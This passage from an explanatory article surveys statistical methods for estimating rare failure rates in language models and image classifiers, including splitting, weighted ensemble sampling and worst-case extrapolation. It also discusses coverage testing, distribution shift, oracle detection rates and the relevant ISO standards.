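| Typical 95% error range with only 128 samples, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million | Within a factor of about 15 |

Even with an error of a factor of 15, a developer could tell whether to expect ten failures a year or ten thousand. It is harder to know whether these results carry over to real failures. A token either appears or doesn't, but an agent can delete something important in many ways that are difficult to list. Yang and colleagues warn that if the signal guiding the retraining misses some of those ways, the penalty can't recover them.

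Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, find rare outputs without retraining the model. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favours unusual texts. They then combine runs that favour such texts to different degrees and correct for the bias. They used this method to estimate how often a very small model trained on children's stories wrote text that was extremely hard to read, and reached probabilities far lower than direct sampling could measure with the same number of tokens. In the rarest cases, doubling the length of the runs sometimes changed the estimate by nearly its own size. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

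### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A tester can also break an improbable event into a series of more probable ones. If a failure means that some score passes a final level L_K, and the levels below it are L₁, L₂ and so on, then

P(failure) = P(pass L₁) × P(pass L₂ | passed L₁) × … × P(pass L_K | passed L_(K−1))

where the vertical bar means "given that". If each of six steps has a probability of 0.1, the failure has a probability of one in a million. A tester can estimate 0.1 fairly well from 1,000 samples, so 6,000 samples might replace several million. At each step, the tester discards the samples that fell short, copies those that passed and changes the copies slightly to get new ones.

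*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token. This is closer to the problem of an image classifier than the earlier examples are, because the input is random but the model always gives the same output for a given input. The score is the target token's lead over its strongest rival. Parulekar and Liu alter the model's internal activations instead of its input text because activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

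The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Methods that searched for input texts that would produce the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. An older method based on activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was the least biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low where the assumed distribution of activations fitted poorly.

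Which method is best depends on how much each kind of error costs. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q with

penalty = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. If we ignore ε and scale the penalty so that it doesn't depend on how rare the event is, errors of a factor of ten cost:

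| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

With α at 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the method that overestimated did better. The second setting seems more sensible for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, because an unnecessary investigation usually does less harm than an unexpected disaster. But a method that scores well because it always guesses high doesn't help decide which of two systems is safer.

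*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to unfinished texts. Suppose a model has started 100 texts, each with a weight of 0.01, and only two look likely to turn harmful. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It also reduces the other 98 texts to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100. If five of the copies end in harmful text and none of the other texts do, the estimated probability of harmful text is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

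The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the texts, because the total weight of each group never changes, but bad grouping makes it noisier. In one test on a small story-writing model, the event had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Grouping the texts by the model's internal activations at first, and by a toxicity score later, was as precise as direct sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less precise than direct sampling, matching what it would achieve with only 0.38 times as many samples.

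Even the best version was unreliable in a single run. Over 40 runs, the estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but their standard deviation was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself. The reference probability was also uncertain because it came from only about 13 toxic stories in just over a million. Liu and colleagues found larger improvements over other methods on modern models, but for events that are not very rare, with probabilities of about 0.25 to 4 per cent.

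### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The methods so far mostly measure one kind of failure on one request or one distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues try to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than anyone has tested. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually refuses. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

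They found that the growth follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls by about the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. An invented example shows the consequences:

| Requests | −ln Q | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |
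| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 36.8% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each might see no failure, but the trend predicts that 100,000 requests would include one that causes a failure more than a third of the time. Jones and colleagues take logarithms, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it.

When the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all misuse tests of this kind, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

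These experiments mostly used the probability of one specific harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of harmful answers in general. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70 per cent. The predictions were good, but the second set was only about twice as large as the first.

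Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use would be a jump of six orders of magnitude. They think the forecasts could extend that far, but checking would require the billions of queries that the method is meant to avoid. Any estimate from ten data points also depends heavily on which requests were sampled, and a dangerous type of request missing from the sample would not affect the forecast.

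### What every estimate assumes

All of these figures apply to a particular distribution of inputs, and they are useful only if the deployed system receives inputs from the same distribution. Suppose the driving system moved from California to Sweden in the earlier example fails on a tenth of snowy scenes and nowhere else. If snow makes up one scene in 100,000 in California and one in 50 in Sweden, the failure rate rises 2,000-fold, from one in a million to one in 500. We could learn nothing about the rate in Sweden from three million tests in California, even if the system passed them all.

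Importance sampling is also hard to apply to images because the correction requires the probability of each input under the use distribution, and nobody can calculate that for a photograph of a road. A tester could substitute a generative model's estimate, but such models can badly misjudge unusual images, as the filters described earlier show.

Most of these methods also require a definition of failure before testing begins. A carmaker could have estimated how often its cars pass stopped school buses only if someone had thought to check. The discovery probability is an exception because it covers anything new, but it doesn't distinguish harmful surprises from harmless ones. Definitions can also change later. Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold and reused their existing samples. At the lowest threshold, estimates from two methods whose sampling was based on the original definition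 were off by about 60 per cent, while weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1 to 14 per cent.

An estimate also depends on how many failures the test oracle detects. If it detects only a share d of them, n tests without an alarm show only that the failure rate is below 3/(d × n). In the experiments on false agreement, comparing two models exposed about two-fifths of the better model's errors. With d at 0.4, showing a rate below one in a million would take 7.5 million tests instead of three million. Even that figure assumes d is the same on rare inputs, where the models may well share more of their errors.

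### Using coverage to choose where to sample

Coverage could help with estimation if testers used it to divide inputs into groups, instead of treating the percentage as a result. They would test each group separately and weight its failure rate by how common the group is:

failure rate = Σ (share of inputs in the group × failure rate in the group)

In the two-neuron network, both neurons are in the top fifth of their range on 1 per cent of inputs, and half of those inputs fail. Suppose a tester draws 100 inputs from this group and 100 from all the others. About 50 of the first 100 will fail and none of the second, so the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.0005. If the tester instead drew all 200 inputs at random, one would fail on average, and the standard error would be about 0.005, as large as the failure rate.

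The tester can measure each group's share without labels by running many recorded inputs through the network and noting which neurons activate. People then need to label only the 200 inputs chosen for testing. This helps a company that has millions of recorded images but little money for labelling.

But this would not be enough to certify the network. The 100 passing tests from the other group show only that that group's failure rate is below 3 per cent, so the upper limit for the whole network is also around 3 per cent. Concentrating tests on a suspicious group measures the failures in that group precisely but leaves the rest no better tested. To rule out other failures at a rate of one in a million, the tester would still need millions of tests or an assumption about where failures can occur.

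Liu and colleagues' experiment is encouraging because it shows that grouping by internal activations can improve an estimate without biasing it. However, they grouped whole patterns of activation by similarity rather than using a neuron coverage criterion. Whether the existing criteria would make good groups for an image classifier remains to be tested.

### What standards ask for

International standards treat coverage and remaining risk separately. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a guide to testing AI-based systems, discusses neuron coverage and related measures such as sign-sign coverage. It also discusses metamorphic testing and back-to-back testing, which compares a system with another version of it. The document is a technical report, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a company can follow it without reaching any particular level of coverage.

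ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm caused by road vehicles when nothing in them has broken, for example because a camera system misreads a scene. Under the standard, manufacturers should set criteria for acceptable risk and provide evidence that the remaining risk meets them, including the risk from hazardous scenarios nobody has yet identified. The standard sets no target for neuron coverage. A manufacturer could use coverage to look for unknown scenarios, but would need other evidence, such as long runs of representative driving, to argue that few remain.

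*Assurances in Software Testing* suggests that certifiers could set a maximum estimated residual risk for each assurance level, and that certificates should state the conditions under which the estimate holds. For a neural network, those conditions would have to include where the test inputs came from, what counted as a failure, and how often the oracle misses a failure.
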